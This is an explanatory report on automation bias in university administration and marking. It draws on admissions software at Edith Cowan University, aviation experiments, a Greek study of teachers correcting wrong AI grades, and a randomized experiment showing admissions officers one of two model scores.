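# Automation bias and the loss of human contact in university administration

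## What universities automate, and what automation bias is

University administration is the work that supports teaching and research, such as admitting applicants, answering students' questions, recording marks, investigating misconduct and noticing who has fallen behind. Universities have run parts of it on computers for decades. In the 2020s they began to use software that also reads documents, scores people and holds conversations, usually with a member of staff nominally in charge. One risk of this arrangement is automation bias, which researchers have studied since the 1990s. It is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, even when contrary evidence is at hand. Another concern is the loss of human contact, which may change how students think of the university even if the software makes no mistakes.

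### One application, from submission to reply

Edith Cowan University, a public university in Western Australia with more than 30,000 students, describes its application process in a web guide, *Applying*. Applicants choose a course, find the pathway that fits their schooling or work experience and upload documents. Staff may email to ask for a missing document. Applicants should allow at least ten working days. Successful applicants receive an offer letter, and unsuccessful applicants can contact the university's Future Students team for advice on other routes.

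Software already decides one small part of admissions by fixed rule. Edith Cowan University's *Whole of Institution Admission Information Set* (2024) describes an automated adjustment for applicants from certain schools in areas of educational disadvantage. It raises an eligible applicant's national admission rank to 70 if the rank is between 60 and 69.95. Applying the rule requires no judgment once someone has listed the schools.

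At other points, software advises staff. In 2023 the university adopted an admissions system to handle more than 60,000 applications a year, according to *ECU adopts Tribal solution to manage admissions* (Bushell-Embling, 2023). In an interview published by Tribal, the supplier, two of the university's managers describe how staff use it. A staff member opens the application, confirms the applicant's qualification, checks it against the rules and submits it to a "decision engine", which holds the prerequisites, quotas and caps for each course and returns a recommendation. The staff member is a reviewer, someone who sees an automated output and may accept, change or reject it. Changing or rejecting the output is called an override. A process has a human in the loop if nothing takes effect until a person acts.

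In October 2026 the university was planning further automation. According to iTnews' *Edith Cowan University is building AI into its admissions process*, the work could lead to automated offers to prospective students, with no human in the loop. How much that matters depends on which decisions the university automates. A mistaken refusal may never come to light, because the applicant goes elsewhere, whereas a mistaken offer tends to become apparent once the student enrols and struggles.

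Software can also replace the conversations around the decision, such as the email about a missing document, the question about progress, or the advice after a refusal. In June 2025, Navitas, a company whose colleges prepare students for entry to partner universities, announced a system that checks applications against academic and English-language requirements and sends a recommendation to the admissions team (Navitas, 2025). The first trial was planned for two colleges, one in Australia and one in England. The application form carries a notice that AI is in use, and the company planned to send applicants AI-generated messages about their progress. Navitas describes its staff as "at the heart of every decision", but under this design they would be absent from much of the correspondence unless the system passed a question to them. Passing a question from software to a person is called escalation.

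### Tools that answer, tools that score and tools that decide

The most common tools answer questions or draft text. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Academic Operations* (Kilgore, 2026) reports 167 responses to a September 2025 survey of US institutions, conducted for the registrars' association AACRAO. Eleven per cent already used AI in academic operations and another 11% were introducing it. Of the 38 institutions in these two groups, 25 had tools that generate text and 22 had chatbots. General-purpose assistants have spread further since. In July, *Western Sydney University rolls out Copilot to all staff* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the university had given Microsoft's Copilot to all its staff, including casual employees, after a pilot with 100 users. At California State University, nearly two-thirds of the staff who answered a survey said they used AI regularly.

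Tools that flag or score people were rarer in Kilgore's survey, where only four of the 38 institutions used machine learning to predict which students would succeed. That figure probably understates the practice, since the survey dealt mainly with timetables, catalogues and curriculum, and Kilgore calls the data exploratory. According to the consultancy BCG, the Illinois Institute of Technology is developing an advising system that combines grades with library use, financial information and dining data. Other such tools estimate whether a chatbot wrote a student's essay, or propose a mark for it. Fortune (2025) reported that some US colleges now use AI to read applicants' essays, sometimes quietly. Every tool that flags people will produce some false positives, which are cases it flags when nothing is wrong.

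Tools that decide without a person are still rare, apart from fixed rules such as Edith Cowan's rank adjustment. The private education company INTO has said that its admissions tool processed 30% of applications in under an hour and that some offers went out in minutes. The Koala, a news site on international education, repeats this claim. That speed leaves little time for a person to read an application carefully, though someone could still have quickly approved each decision.

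NORC's *Artificial Intelligence in Graduate Education* (2026) gives the best sense of how common these uses are. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, invited the heads of 299 US graduate schools to take part between March and June 2025, and 159 did. Of these, 43 used AI in office operations, 31 to communicate with students, 28 in recruitment, 16 in admissions and 13 in planning enrolment. About one participating school in ten therefore used it for any part of admissions. The figures are more than a year old and cover only graduate education. Some of the deans who met in November 2025 to discuss the findings preferred to reverse the usual order, with the software listing candidates whom a tired or biased committee may have overlooked and the committee then reconsidering them.

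Whether software only scores or also decides depends on what reviewers do with its recommendations. If they accept every one, the software effectively makes the decisions, even if the university describes it as advisory.

### The argument from staffing

Saving money is a large part of automation's appeal. Times Higher Education's *‘Painful job losses likely’ as AI fills university admin roles* (2025) summarised an essay by Ant Bagshaw, deputy chief executive of the Australian Public Policy Institute, who argued that universities are short of money and that only staff cuts yield real and lasting savings. He granted that generative AI makes errors and can be biased, but said that the present system is also flawed and that "we should choose the cheaper one". He exempted roles in which human contact makes a material difference, and he thought that mass enrolment had already made universities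 impersonal.

Edith Cowan's experience fits the first half of that argument. Its managers told Tribal that the university had reduced the admissions team during the pandemic and then processed 68,000 applications in 2022, about 270 per working day. They did not expect approval for more staff. Sending work offshore had not solved the problem, because a new person needed six months of training to process an international application. "You need something that's making decisions for you," one of them said. They said the software cleared the backlog. This account comes from a supplier's success story, which gives no figures on wrong decisions.

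Bhardwaj, in *Universities should not be adopting AI to automate their own absurdities* (October 2026), argues that AI will add administrative work instead of saving it. It will bring its own policies, forms, trackers and oversight roles, he says, and will preserve processes that universities ought to abolish. Neither he nor Bagshaw gives measurements. The EduLedger argues that automation gives staff more time for face-to-face support, and reports that South Carolina State University regained 400 staff hours after it introduced chatbots. The saved time can go to students only if the university keeps the posts.

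### Three ways to get an automated output wrong

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong automated output. Suppose an admissions system has the wrong entry for a foreign diploma and recommends refusal. The transcript on the reviewer's screen shows that the applicant qualifies, but the reviewer confirms the refusal. Edith Cowan's managers mention a similar problem with an applicant from a country that nobody had yet entered in the system's library, though staff noticed and could add the rules themselves.

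An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the software did not flag it. For example, a system that flags at-risk students may rely on grades, and a student who stopped attending two weeks ago still has good ones. The adviser has an email from a worried tutor but does not call the student because the system shows no alert.

Reviewers can also give an automated output less weight than it deserves, often after seeing the tool err. This is called algorithm aversion. An adviser who has telephoned three "at risk" students and found them all well may ignore the fourth alert, which is correct. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023), an article on administrative law, describes a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants began by trusting an automated aid. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable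 aids unless the experimenters explained why the aid might err. The explanation restored reliance even where the aid did not merit it, so explaining a tool does not guarantee that people will use it well.

One way to tell automation bias from sensible use is to measure algorithmic sensitivity, which is how much a decision changes when the reviewer sees a more favourable score for the same person. An experimenter can give two groups of reviewers the same file with different scores and compare their decisions. If the score is informative, some change is reasonable, and no change at all suggests algorithm aversion. A large change suggests automation bias if the file contradicts the score.

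### Where the idea came from

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition that Kazim and Tomlinson note is still widely used. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick followed in 1999 with an experiment that compared the same cockpit tasks with and without an automated aid. Aviation Today (2000) called it the first direct comparison of its kind. Skitka describes the design in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

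Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid could miss events or give faulty advice, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

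Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), even though they knew that the instruments contradicting those instructions were correct, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Over the whole session, however, the aided group did better, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. An organisation that looked only at average accuracy would have judged the aid a success and overlooked the harm, which was limited to the events that the aid got wrong.

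Those percentages are a poor guide to how often an admissions officer would err, because the students had no expertise and little at stake, and a gauge stayed in its red zone for only ten seconds. An admissions officer usually has more time but no instrument that is guaranteed to be right. The pattern still carries over to admissions, with better results overall and worse results where the software fails. Professional pilots also trusted faulty automation. Aviation Today reported that in a related simulation virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they said afterwards that such a warning alone was not sufficient evidence of a fire.

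In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 studies, with a focus on healthcare, and judged the effect to be fairly robust across fields. They also found that in most of the research, people performed better overall with computer support, as in the cockpit experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a later experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and even among very experienced ones it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

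The studies closest to university administration did not find automation bias. Kazim and Tomlinson report three Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, with 2,854 participants. Participants played school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. Each saw a written evaluation and a numerical prediction of performance, which the researchers attributed either to an algorithm or to a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and the civil servants in the third experiment were less likely to. That experiment followed a national scandal over an algorithm that had singled out benefit claimants partly by nationality, which may explain their caution. In the second experiment, however, participants relied more on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. The decisions in these experiments were hypothetical, concerned school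 staff, and were made by people with little experience of such tools. The results are still evidence against assuming that an office reviewer will defer to software as a pilot does. Pilots may defer more because they are more familiar with their tools, in which case deference in universities would grow as the tools become routine.

### Why people defer

Skitka and her colleagues' first explanation for automation bias was that it saves effort. Checking takes work, the aid is usually right, and people tend to choose the easiest option. The researchers also suggested that people see a computer as an authority that is smarter than they are, and defer to it as they would to a superior. A third explanation is diffused responsibility, in which people who share a task with a machine, as with a colleague, feel less responsible for it and try less hard.

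The 1999 data give the third explanation some support. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, as did students who thought it made them more accurate, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. Blind belief in the machine fits less well, because on average the students thought the aid was about 81% reliable, when it was 94% reliable, and still followed its wrong instructions. Correlations in a group of 39 do not establish what caused the errors. In a second experiment in Skitka's report, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Having a partner made no difference to the number of errors, and neither did the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Training that described the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but left omission errors unchanged.

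Workload is the other main explanation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention. Later work by Lyell and Coiera, which Kazim and Tomlinson summarise, found automation bias even in people with only one task, provided the output was hard to verify. Too little work may also be a problem, because attention drifts. Kazim and Tomlinson add that an overloaded person may rely on a system they do not much trust. In universities, the offices with the most reason to buy such software are also those where staff are too busy to check it properly.

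### Trust in the tool and trust in the university

Trust in a tool is the belief that it works properly, for instance that a chatbot gives the right enrolment deadline. Institutional trust is the belief that the university is competent, honest and concerned for the people it deals with. A student can have either without the other. One of Edith Cowan's managers told Tribal about an applicant who received an offer within about 12 hours and phoned the university, afraid that it was a scam. The offer was genuine and the software had worked as intended, but its speed made the applicant doubt that the offer came from the university until a person cleared the matter up by phone.

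That call suggests that personal contact could matter partly because it lets people notice errors and explain decisions. A student who talks to an adviser can mention an illness that no database records, and the adviser can say which rule led to a refusal and who can change the decision. Without such a conversation, a false positive can stand for months, as students in Australia found after their university wrongly accused them of misconduct. Lawmakers who require human oversight rely on much the same mechanism.

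Human contact could also matter when the decision is correct. Procedural fairness is the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, regardless of the result, including whether they hear the person concerned and give reasons. People may accept a refusal more readily if they believe that someone considered their case. A student quoted in *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges* (Holman, 2025) said of admission applications, "I think the people should actually read it." Some institutions in Kilgore's survey gave the loss of human contact as a reason for not adopting AI.

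The two benefits, fewer errors and a hearing for students, call for different remedies. A second reviewer who checks each file might catch more errors without the applicant ever knowing that anyone had looked. Students could get a hearing from a friendly adviser, but an adviser with no power to override the software couldn't correct its mistakes.

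## Teachers who were asked to correct wrong marks

Staff who check automated outputs protect students only if they are willing to change them. The most direct test of this in education took place in schools. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos gave 1,339 Greek school teachers a piece of student work with a wrong mark and asked them what mark it deserved. The researchers told some teachers that an AI grading system had set the mark, and others that a colleague had. When the mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from AI corrected less of the error. When it was too high, the researchers found no clear difference between the two groups.

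### Four versions of one exercise

Each teacher saw one exercise from their own subject, such as mathematics, science or Ancient Greek. It had five answers, each listed as right or wrong. The suggested mark was always 5 out of 10. In the harsh version four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version one was right, so the fair mark was 2. A computer randomly chose which version a teacher saw and whether the label on the mark named a colleague or an AI system, which made four groups.

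The researchers devised the scenarios with a focus group that included three educators. No AI had marked any of the work, but the researchers checked that ChatGPT-4o made similar mistakes. Within each version, the work and the suggested mark were the same under both labels, so any difference between the groups must come from chance or from what the teachers believed about the mark's source.

Teachers then entered their own mark. Goulas and colleagues measured the distance between that mark and the fair one, in either direction, and called it the grading fairness gap. When the fair mark was 8, a teacher who raised the harsh 5 to a 7 had a gap of 1, and a teacher who confirmed the 5 had a gap of 3. The researchers deliberately let teachers work out the fair mark by counting the right answers, so that an uncorrected mark would reflect reluctance to overrule its source and not the difficulty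 of the work.

### Where the 22% comes from

The main result is that the gap for harsh marks was 22% larger under the AI label. The paper's figures, in points on the ten-point scale, are these:

| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
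| Too lenient | 2 | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

The 22% comes from a regression, a statistical model that estimated the effect of the label by comparing teachers within the same county and field and adjusting for characteristics such as age, education and experience. The estimated effect was 0.300 points, which is 22% of 1.384. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.200 points, or 14%. Adjusting for county and field alone gave 0.264 points, or 19%. The averages in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its table, but both give the same percentages.

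Random assignment should make the groups alike on average, so adjustment usually changes an estimate little. Here it raised the estimate from 14% to 22%. The confidence interval runs from about 8% to 36% of the baseline and easily includes 14%, so the change doesn't suggest a mistake, but 22% is less exact than it sounds. On a 100-point scale, the student lost two or three marks because of the AI label.

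Most of the uncorrected error was unrelated to AI. If every teacher had confirmed the harsh 5, the average gap from the fair mark would have been 3 points. Teachers corrected a little more than half of that gap when they thought a colleague had set the mark, and a little less than half when they thought AI had. We can't tell from the experiment how much the suggested mark itself kept them from correcting further, because no group marked the exercise without one. Some teachers may have thought that four right answers out of five deserved a 7. The effect of the label remained when the researchers moved the fair mark by one point.

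Teachers corrected lenient marks less than harsh ones, and an average gap of more than 1.8 points remained. The paper's summary says that they corrected lenient mistakes "equally well", which means equally well under both labels. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, suggests that lenient marks were corrected less because teachers tended to mark generously, which moved their marks towards the fair mark of 8 in the harsh version and away from the fair mark of 2 in the lenient one.

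The lenient results also do not rule out an effect of the AI label. Their confidence interval includes an effect of 0.300 points, the same as for harsh marks. The claim that direction matters therefore depends largely on a further test, in which Goulas and colleagues combined both versions in one model and found that the label's effect differed significantly between them.

The public plan for the experiment, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, does not mention that comparison. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) registered it in December 2024, before the study began. They planned to put 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label, and measure how close the teachers' marks came to the first grader's. The harsh and lenient versions may appear in parts of the registration that are not public. Without the split, the result would have been much less striking. Averaged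 over both versions, the AI label kept teachers' marks only about 0.04 points closer to the suggested mark in the unadjusted averages, or about 0.10 in the adjusted estimates.

### Distrust and deference

The teachers did not think highly of AI as a grader. After entering their own mark, they rated the AI or colleague who had set the first mark on ability, understanding, fairness, good intentions and responsibility, from −5 to +5. They rated the AI well below the colleague, by around two points on several of these qualities in the lenient version. At the end of the survey, they averaged 0.03 on the same scale for whether AI can grade fairly, −1.03 for whether they would let it grade, and −1.33 for whether that would be ethical. Yet 48% used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons.

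Some teachers explained their doubts in writing. One asked whether AI could take account of a student's absence through illness. Another described the dilemma of marking a child who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. Three-quarters of the critical comments were about moral matters like these, and the rest were about technical limits. In an interview for Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026), Megalokonomou said that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant" and called this gap between the teachers' opinions and their behaviour the most surprising finding.

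The averages don't fully support that conclusion, because the teachers who distrusted AI may not have been the ones who deferred to it. For harsh marks, the estimated effect of the AI label was 0.486 points among teachers who rated their own technological skills highly, 0.463 among those under 51, 0.442 among those with a master's degree or doctorate and 0.533 among humanities teachers. The effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons, since some of the confidence intervals overlap. Still, if the technologically confident teachers also had a higher opinion of AI, that would explain part of the contradiction.

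The researchers argue that teachers deferred to a harsh AI because they saw it as competent and accountable. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* quotes Megalokonomou on the AI: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The researchers support their explanation with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. Perceived ability accounted for 0.218 of the 0.300 points, or 73%, and perceived responsibility for 0.143 points, or 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers analysed each quality separately and the ratings overlap.

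This explanation has two weaknesses. The first is that teachers rated the grader after they had decided on their mark. As Silicon Canals points out, someone who has just let a mark stand has a reason to speak well of the grader. Goulas and colleagues chose this order so that the questions would not influence the marks, and they describe the mediation results as suggestive.

The ratings are a bigger problem. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague even in the harsh version, although the difference was smaller there. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that teachers deferred more to the AI because its label raised perceived ability. Teachers thought less of a harsh colleague than of a lenient one, but their opinion of the AI hardly depended on the direction of its error. The difference may therefore have narrowed because teachers held harshness against a person but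 not against software, which they saw as applying fixed rules, rather than because the harsh AI gained respect. This still does not explain why they followed the grader they rated lower.

### Three Dutch experiments with a different result

In three experiments on teachers' contracts, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find that participants deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert. The experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and those in the third were civil servants.

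Participants in the second experiment gave extra weight to low scores for teachers with Moroccan names. This is an example of selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype or an existing belief and to discount it otherwise. Whether the score came from the algorithm or the expert made no significant difference, so the bias lay in how people used advice, not in special trust in software. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, perhaps because the benefits scandal had made them more alert. The two researchers designed a follow-up, *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, to test whether making people accountable for their decisions beforehand would reduce selective adherence.

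Selective adherence is harder to notice than general deference because an overall override rate doesn't show differences between groups. If reviewers at a university overrode 15% of unfavourable scores for one ethnic group and 5% for another, the overall rate could be 10%, which might look like healthy scrutiny. Students in the second group would nevertheless have less protection from the software's errors.

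The Greek and Dutch results may disagree partly because the studies compared machines with different kinds of people. The Greek study compared AI with a colleague, whose judgment carries no more authority than the teachers' own. The Dutch study compared an algorithm with an expert, to whom many people would defer anyway. Both designs measure whether people defer more to a machine than to a person, so a null result does not show that participants checked the advice properly, because they may have trusted both sources too much.

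The outcomes also differ, since a mark on a ten-point scale can shift by 0.2 or 0.3 points, but an effect that small may not change a decision about someone's contract. The Dutch participants also had no equivalent of the list of right and wrong answers. They had to weigh a written evaluation against a number, and could reasonably disagree about which should count for more.

Timing may matter too. The Dutch experiments took place before ChatGPT was released, while the Greek one took place when nearly half of the teachers used such tools every week. If familiarity encourages deference, the Greek result is the better guide to universities now. The stronger effect among technologically confident teachers fits this idea, but neither team tested it.

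*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of specialists doing familiar work found much weaker evidence or none. On that pattern, the Greek teachers should have been less prone to automation bias than the Dutch citizens in the first two experiments, so expertise does not explain the difference. The teachers were specialists, but no student's grade depended on their answers, and half of them finished the whole survey in 7.2 minutes or less.

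Saving effort is not a full explanation either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer errors when correcting them took effort. The Greek teachers had to enter a mark whether or not they agreed with the suggestion, so confirming the 5 saved them little work except counting the right answers. It would also have saved the same effort under either label.

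Deference may not be the usual mistake, despite the Greek and Dutch results. In an experiment with 1,592 members of the American public and a group of cadets from the US Military Academy, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that the public followed wrong algorithmic advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often showed algorithm aversion, ignoring advice that was right. The Greek experiment could not detect this, because every suggested mark was wrong. If a system is usually right, teachers could do more harm by rejecting its good marks than by accepting its bad ones. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, registered a second experiment that would address this. They hoped to recruit 1,500 teachers, who would see no suggested mark, an AI mark, or an AI mark with a short reason. Only some of the AI marks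 would be accurate.

### From school teachers to university markers

Some university checks already resemble the Greek experiment. In one method at Leeds Beckett University, a second marker samples work that has the first marker's marks and comments attached. *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, a study of 400 school examination scripts from 2004, notes that two examiners agree more when the second knows how the first marked. The second examiner may have learned something from the comments, or may simply have been influenced by the first mark. Either way, the habit of relying on a visible mark is older than AI marking, and it will continue at a university that replaces the first marker with software.

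AI graders also make errors like those the Greek teachers missed. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven current models marked student projects lower than teaching assistants had, by an average of 6 to 48 points out of 100 depending on the model. The Greek error was equivalent to 30 points. Other tools mark too high, as Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports for undergraduate bioscience essays. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment* found that AI marks bunched towards the middle. If the Greek result carries over, reviewers would be least likely to correct the marks of the strongest students, whose work such a tool marks down.

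University markers resemble the Greek teachers who deferred most. Many have postgraduate degrees, and those in the humanities judge work against loose criteria. But a university essay has no list of right and wrong answers, so the size of the effect found among the Greek teachers can't be applied to it. Goulas and colleagues say that ambiguity, fatigue and time pressure could make people either rely more on the software or judge more independently.

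People who know their job is to oversee a grader may behave differently. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which groups from computer science and psychology oversaw tests that an AI had marked. Most began by marking every test themselves and comparing the results, which should catch many errors but saves no time. Some participants looked specifically for students whom the AI had failed by giving them too few points. This concern about harsh errors is the opposite of what the Greek result would suggest, although small workshops cannot show how often people would act on it.

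The Greek teachers also had no relationship with the student whose work they marked. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys on managers who could choose whether to follow an algorithm's ratings of their staff. It attributes the managers' uneven use of those ratings to a wish to protect working relationships. A dissertation supervisor may resist a harsh mark for a similar reason, whereas someone marking 200 anonymous scripts would not. Anonymity also has a benefit, because it gives markers less opportunity for the selective adherence that the Dutch researchers found, but admissions files and misconduct cases usually include names.

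A university choosing between AI and human first markers also needs to know how often each makes harsh errors, which the Greek experiment did not measure. By the experiment's adjusted estimate, the average harsh error left a gap of 1.384 points after review when teachers attributed it to a colleague and about 1.684 points when they attributed it to AI. If AI made such errors 18% less often than human markers, students would therefore be no worse off in total, even with teachers' greater deference to AI.

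## Admissions officers shown one of two scores

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment in which admissions officers at a highly selective American university, unlike the Greek teachers, made real decisions. The researchers randomly chose which of two computer-generated scores the officers saw beside each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 admissions cycle. The scores came from two models of similar accuracy that often gave the same applicant different scores. Applicants whose files showed the higher score were admitted slightly more often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

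### Two models, one applicant

The university had long used SAT scores to sort applications into three pools. Staff read every file but started with the top pool. This method no longer worked once the pandemic made the tests optional. In *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023) proposed using a model trained on the university's past decisions instead. They tested it on 2,650 past applications. The 1,509 that the model ranked highest included 91.9% of the applicants who were eventually admitted, compared with 82.5% for the 1,509 in the SAT-based top pool.

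They advised against showing officers an individual's predicted probability of admission. In a group with a predicted rate of 90%, nine applicants in ten may be certain to get in and the tenth certain to be refused, perhaps because of a recommendation letter that wasn't in the model's data. Officers should therefore see only an applicant's decile, or tenth of the applicant pool, with 10 marking the highest predicted chances.

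For the experiment, the researchers built two models of this kind, both gradient-boosted decision trees. This method adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Both models used the same information from the application form, including grades, courses, essays, activities and demographic details, but not recommendation letters or SAT or ACT scores. They differed only in their training data, which covered applicants from 2020–21 for Model 1 and applicants from both 2019–20 and 2020–21 for Model 2.

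One measure of accuracy is how often a model ranks a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one. On 2020–21 applications kept out of training, Model 1 ranked the admitted applicant higher 86.9% of the time and Model 2 87.8%. On early applications for the following year, the figures were 80.9% and 82.0%.

Even so, the models gave different deciles to 73.2% of the applicants in the experiment. In about 45% of these disagreements, the scores were only one decile apart, which can happen when an applicant is near the line between two deciles. But roughly a fifth of all applicants received scores that differed by three deciles or more.

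Two equally accurate models can disagree about an applicant because they can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Researchers call this problem predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun, in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), found that, across eight datasets, between 4% and 53% of people received conflicting predictions from models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the best. The underlying difficulty is that data do not determine a unique probability for many individuals, as *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains. A university sees each applicant accepted or refused only once, so it cannot observe what her chance "really" was. The paper argues, however, that a substantial disagreement between two models can expose errors in at least one of them, and that correcting those errors brings the models close to agreement.

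Selective admissions seem especially prone to the problem. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found more of it among minority groups and where the two outcomes are hard to tell apart. This university refused about 19 applicants in 20, so most people in the middle of its ranking probably had similar, very low predicted chances, and a slight change in the model could move them by several deciles. The university's priorities may also have shifted between years. Model 2 scored first-generation students and applicants from under-represented minorities about half a decile higher than Model 1 did. Lee and colleagues attribute this to different admission patterns in the two training years, so the disagreement was not all statistical noise.

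Random variation in the training data alone can still change which applicants a model ranks highest. In *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support*, Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024) trained 1,000 models on random resamples of the same university's data and checked which applicants each model put in the top fifth. They found that 9% of applicants were consistently in the top fifth, meaning in at least about 97.5% of the models. Another 60% were consistently outside it, and the placement of the other 31% depended on the resample. More than half of the applicants in any one model's top fifth were therefore there partly by chance. When the researchers removed race from the data, as a 2023 Supreme Court ruling now requires, the share consistently in the top fifth fell to 5%.

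This problem is more serious in some fields than in others. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that it may be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests, because its severity depends on how much the models' predictions overlap. At this university, the resampled models mostly agreed about who fell outside the top fifth, but agreed much less about who belonged in it.

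### A coin toss for each file

The researchers computed both scores before anyone read an application. A random draw then determined which one to display, so 9,765 files carried Model 1's score and 9,780 carried Model 2's. The officers did not know which model had produced the score they saw.

Both scores were ones that the university could reasonably have used anyway. It had already decided that it needed a scoring tool. Staff still read every file, and they admitted or eliminated no one on the score alone. An ethics board approved the study. The most direct way to learn whether officers follow a score would be to put false ones in some files, but an applicant could lose a university place as a result, and no ethics board should allow that.

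Model 2 was slightly more accurate, so one could object that half the applicants got a score from the weaker model. The researchers answer that Model 2 also relied on older data, which might have made it worse in the new cycle, so nobody could know beforehand which model was better. This seems right, and using one model for everyone would hardly have been fairer, because a university that does so also chooses arbitrarily between defensible scores, and does it for every applicant at once.

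The experiment measured algorithmic sensitivity, which Lee and colleagues define for applicants on whom the models disagreed:

AS = E[Y(H) − Y(L) | S₁ ≠ S₂]

S₁ and S₂ are the two models' scores for one applicant, and H and L are the higher and lower of the two. Y(H) is 1 if the applicant would be admitted when officers see the higher score and 0 if not, and Y(L) is the same for the lower score. E is the average over these applicants. A value of zero means that the score shown made no difference on average. A positive value means that showing the higher score made admission more likely, and a negative value means less likely.

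Nobody can observe the same applicant's outcome under both scores, but because the score shown was drawn at random, the researchers could compare similar groups. Among applicants whom Model 1 scored higher, they compared those whose files showed Model 1's score with those whose files showed Model 2's. They did the reverse for applicants whom Model 2 scored higher, and averaged the two results with nearly equal weights (0.501 and 0.499).

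| Applicants | Number | Admitted, higher score shown | Admitted, lower score shown | Difference in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | 0.29 (0.48) |
| Model 2 gave the higher score | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | 0.56 (0.46) |
| All disagreements | 14,305 | about 4.4% | about 4.0% | 0.42 (0.33) |

If the score had no effect, a difference of at least 0.42 points would occur about one time in five (p = 0.21). The university admitted 5.44% of all applicants in the experiment. The rate was lower among applicants the models disagreed about, because the models agreed most often on the clearest cases, including the strongest candidates.

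### How large an effect could remain

The 95% confidence interval is 0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.33, or from −0.23 to 1.07 percentage points. Lee and colleagues say that this rules out effects larger than roughly one point, but one point is a quarter of the admission chance for applicants whose files showed the lower score, which was only about 4%. In relative terms, the interval runs from a 6% reduction to a 27% increase, with a best estimate of an 11% increase.

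About 7,150 applicants had the lower score on their file. With the higher score, about 30 more of them would have got in if the best estimate is right, or about 75 at the top of the interval. Places were limited, so other applicants would have lost theirs. An admissions office could easily overlook an effect this small, but it would matter a great deal to those applicants.

Low admission rates can also hide an effect, because an applicant with almost no chance will be refused whatever the score. The researchers therefore looked separately at 3,561 applicants who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model and a different score from the other. Over 9% of them were admitted. They found no consistent effect in this group either, but the smaller sample makes the estimate less precise, and an increase of about a quarter in the chance of admission remains possible. The estimates for particular groups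 are also imprecise. The estimate for under-represented minorities was 1.56 points, with a standard error of 1.24, so the researchers can't rule out the kind of selective adherence that the Dutch experiment found.

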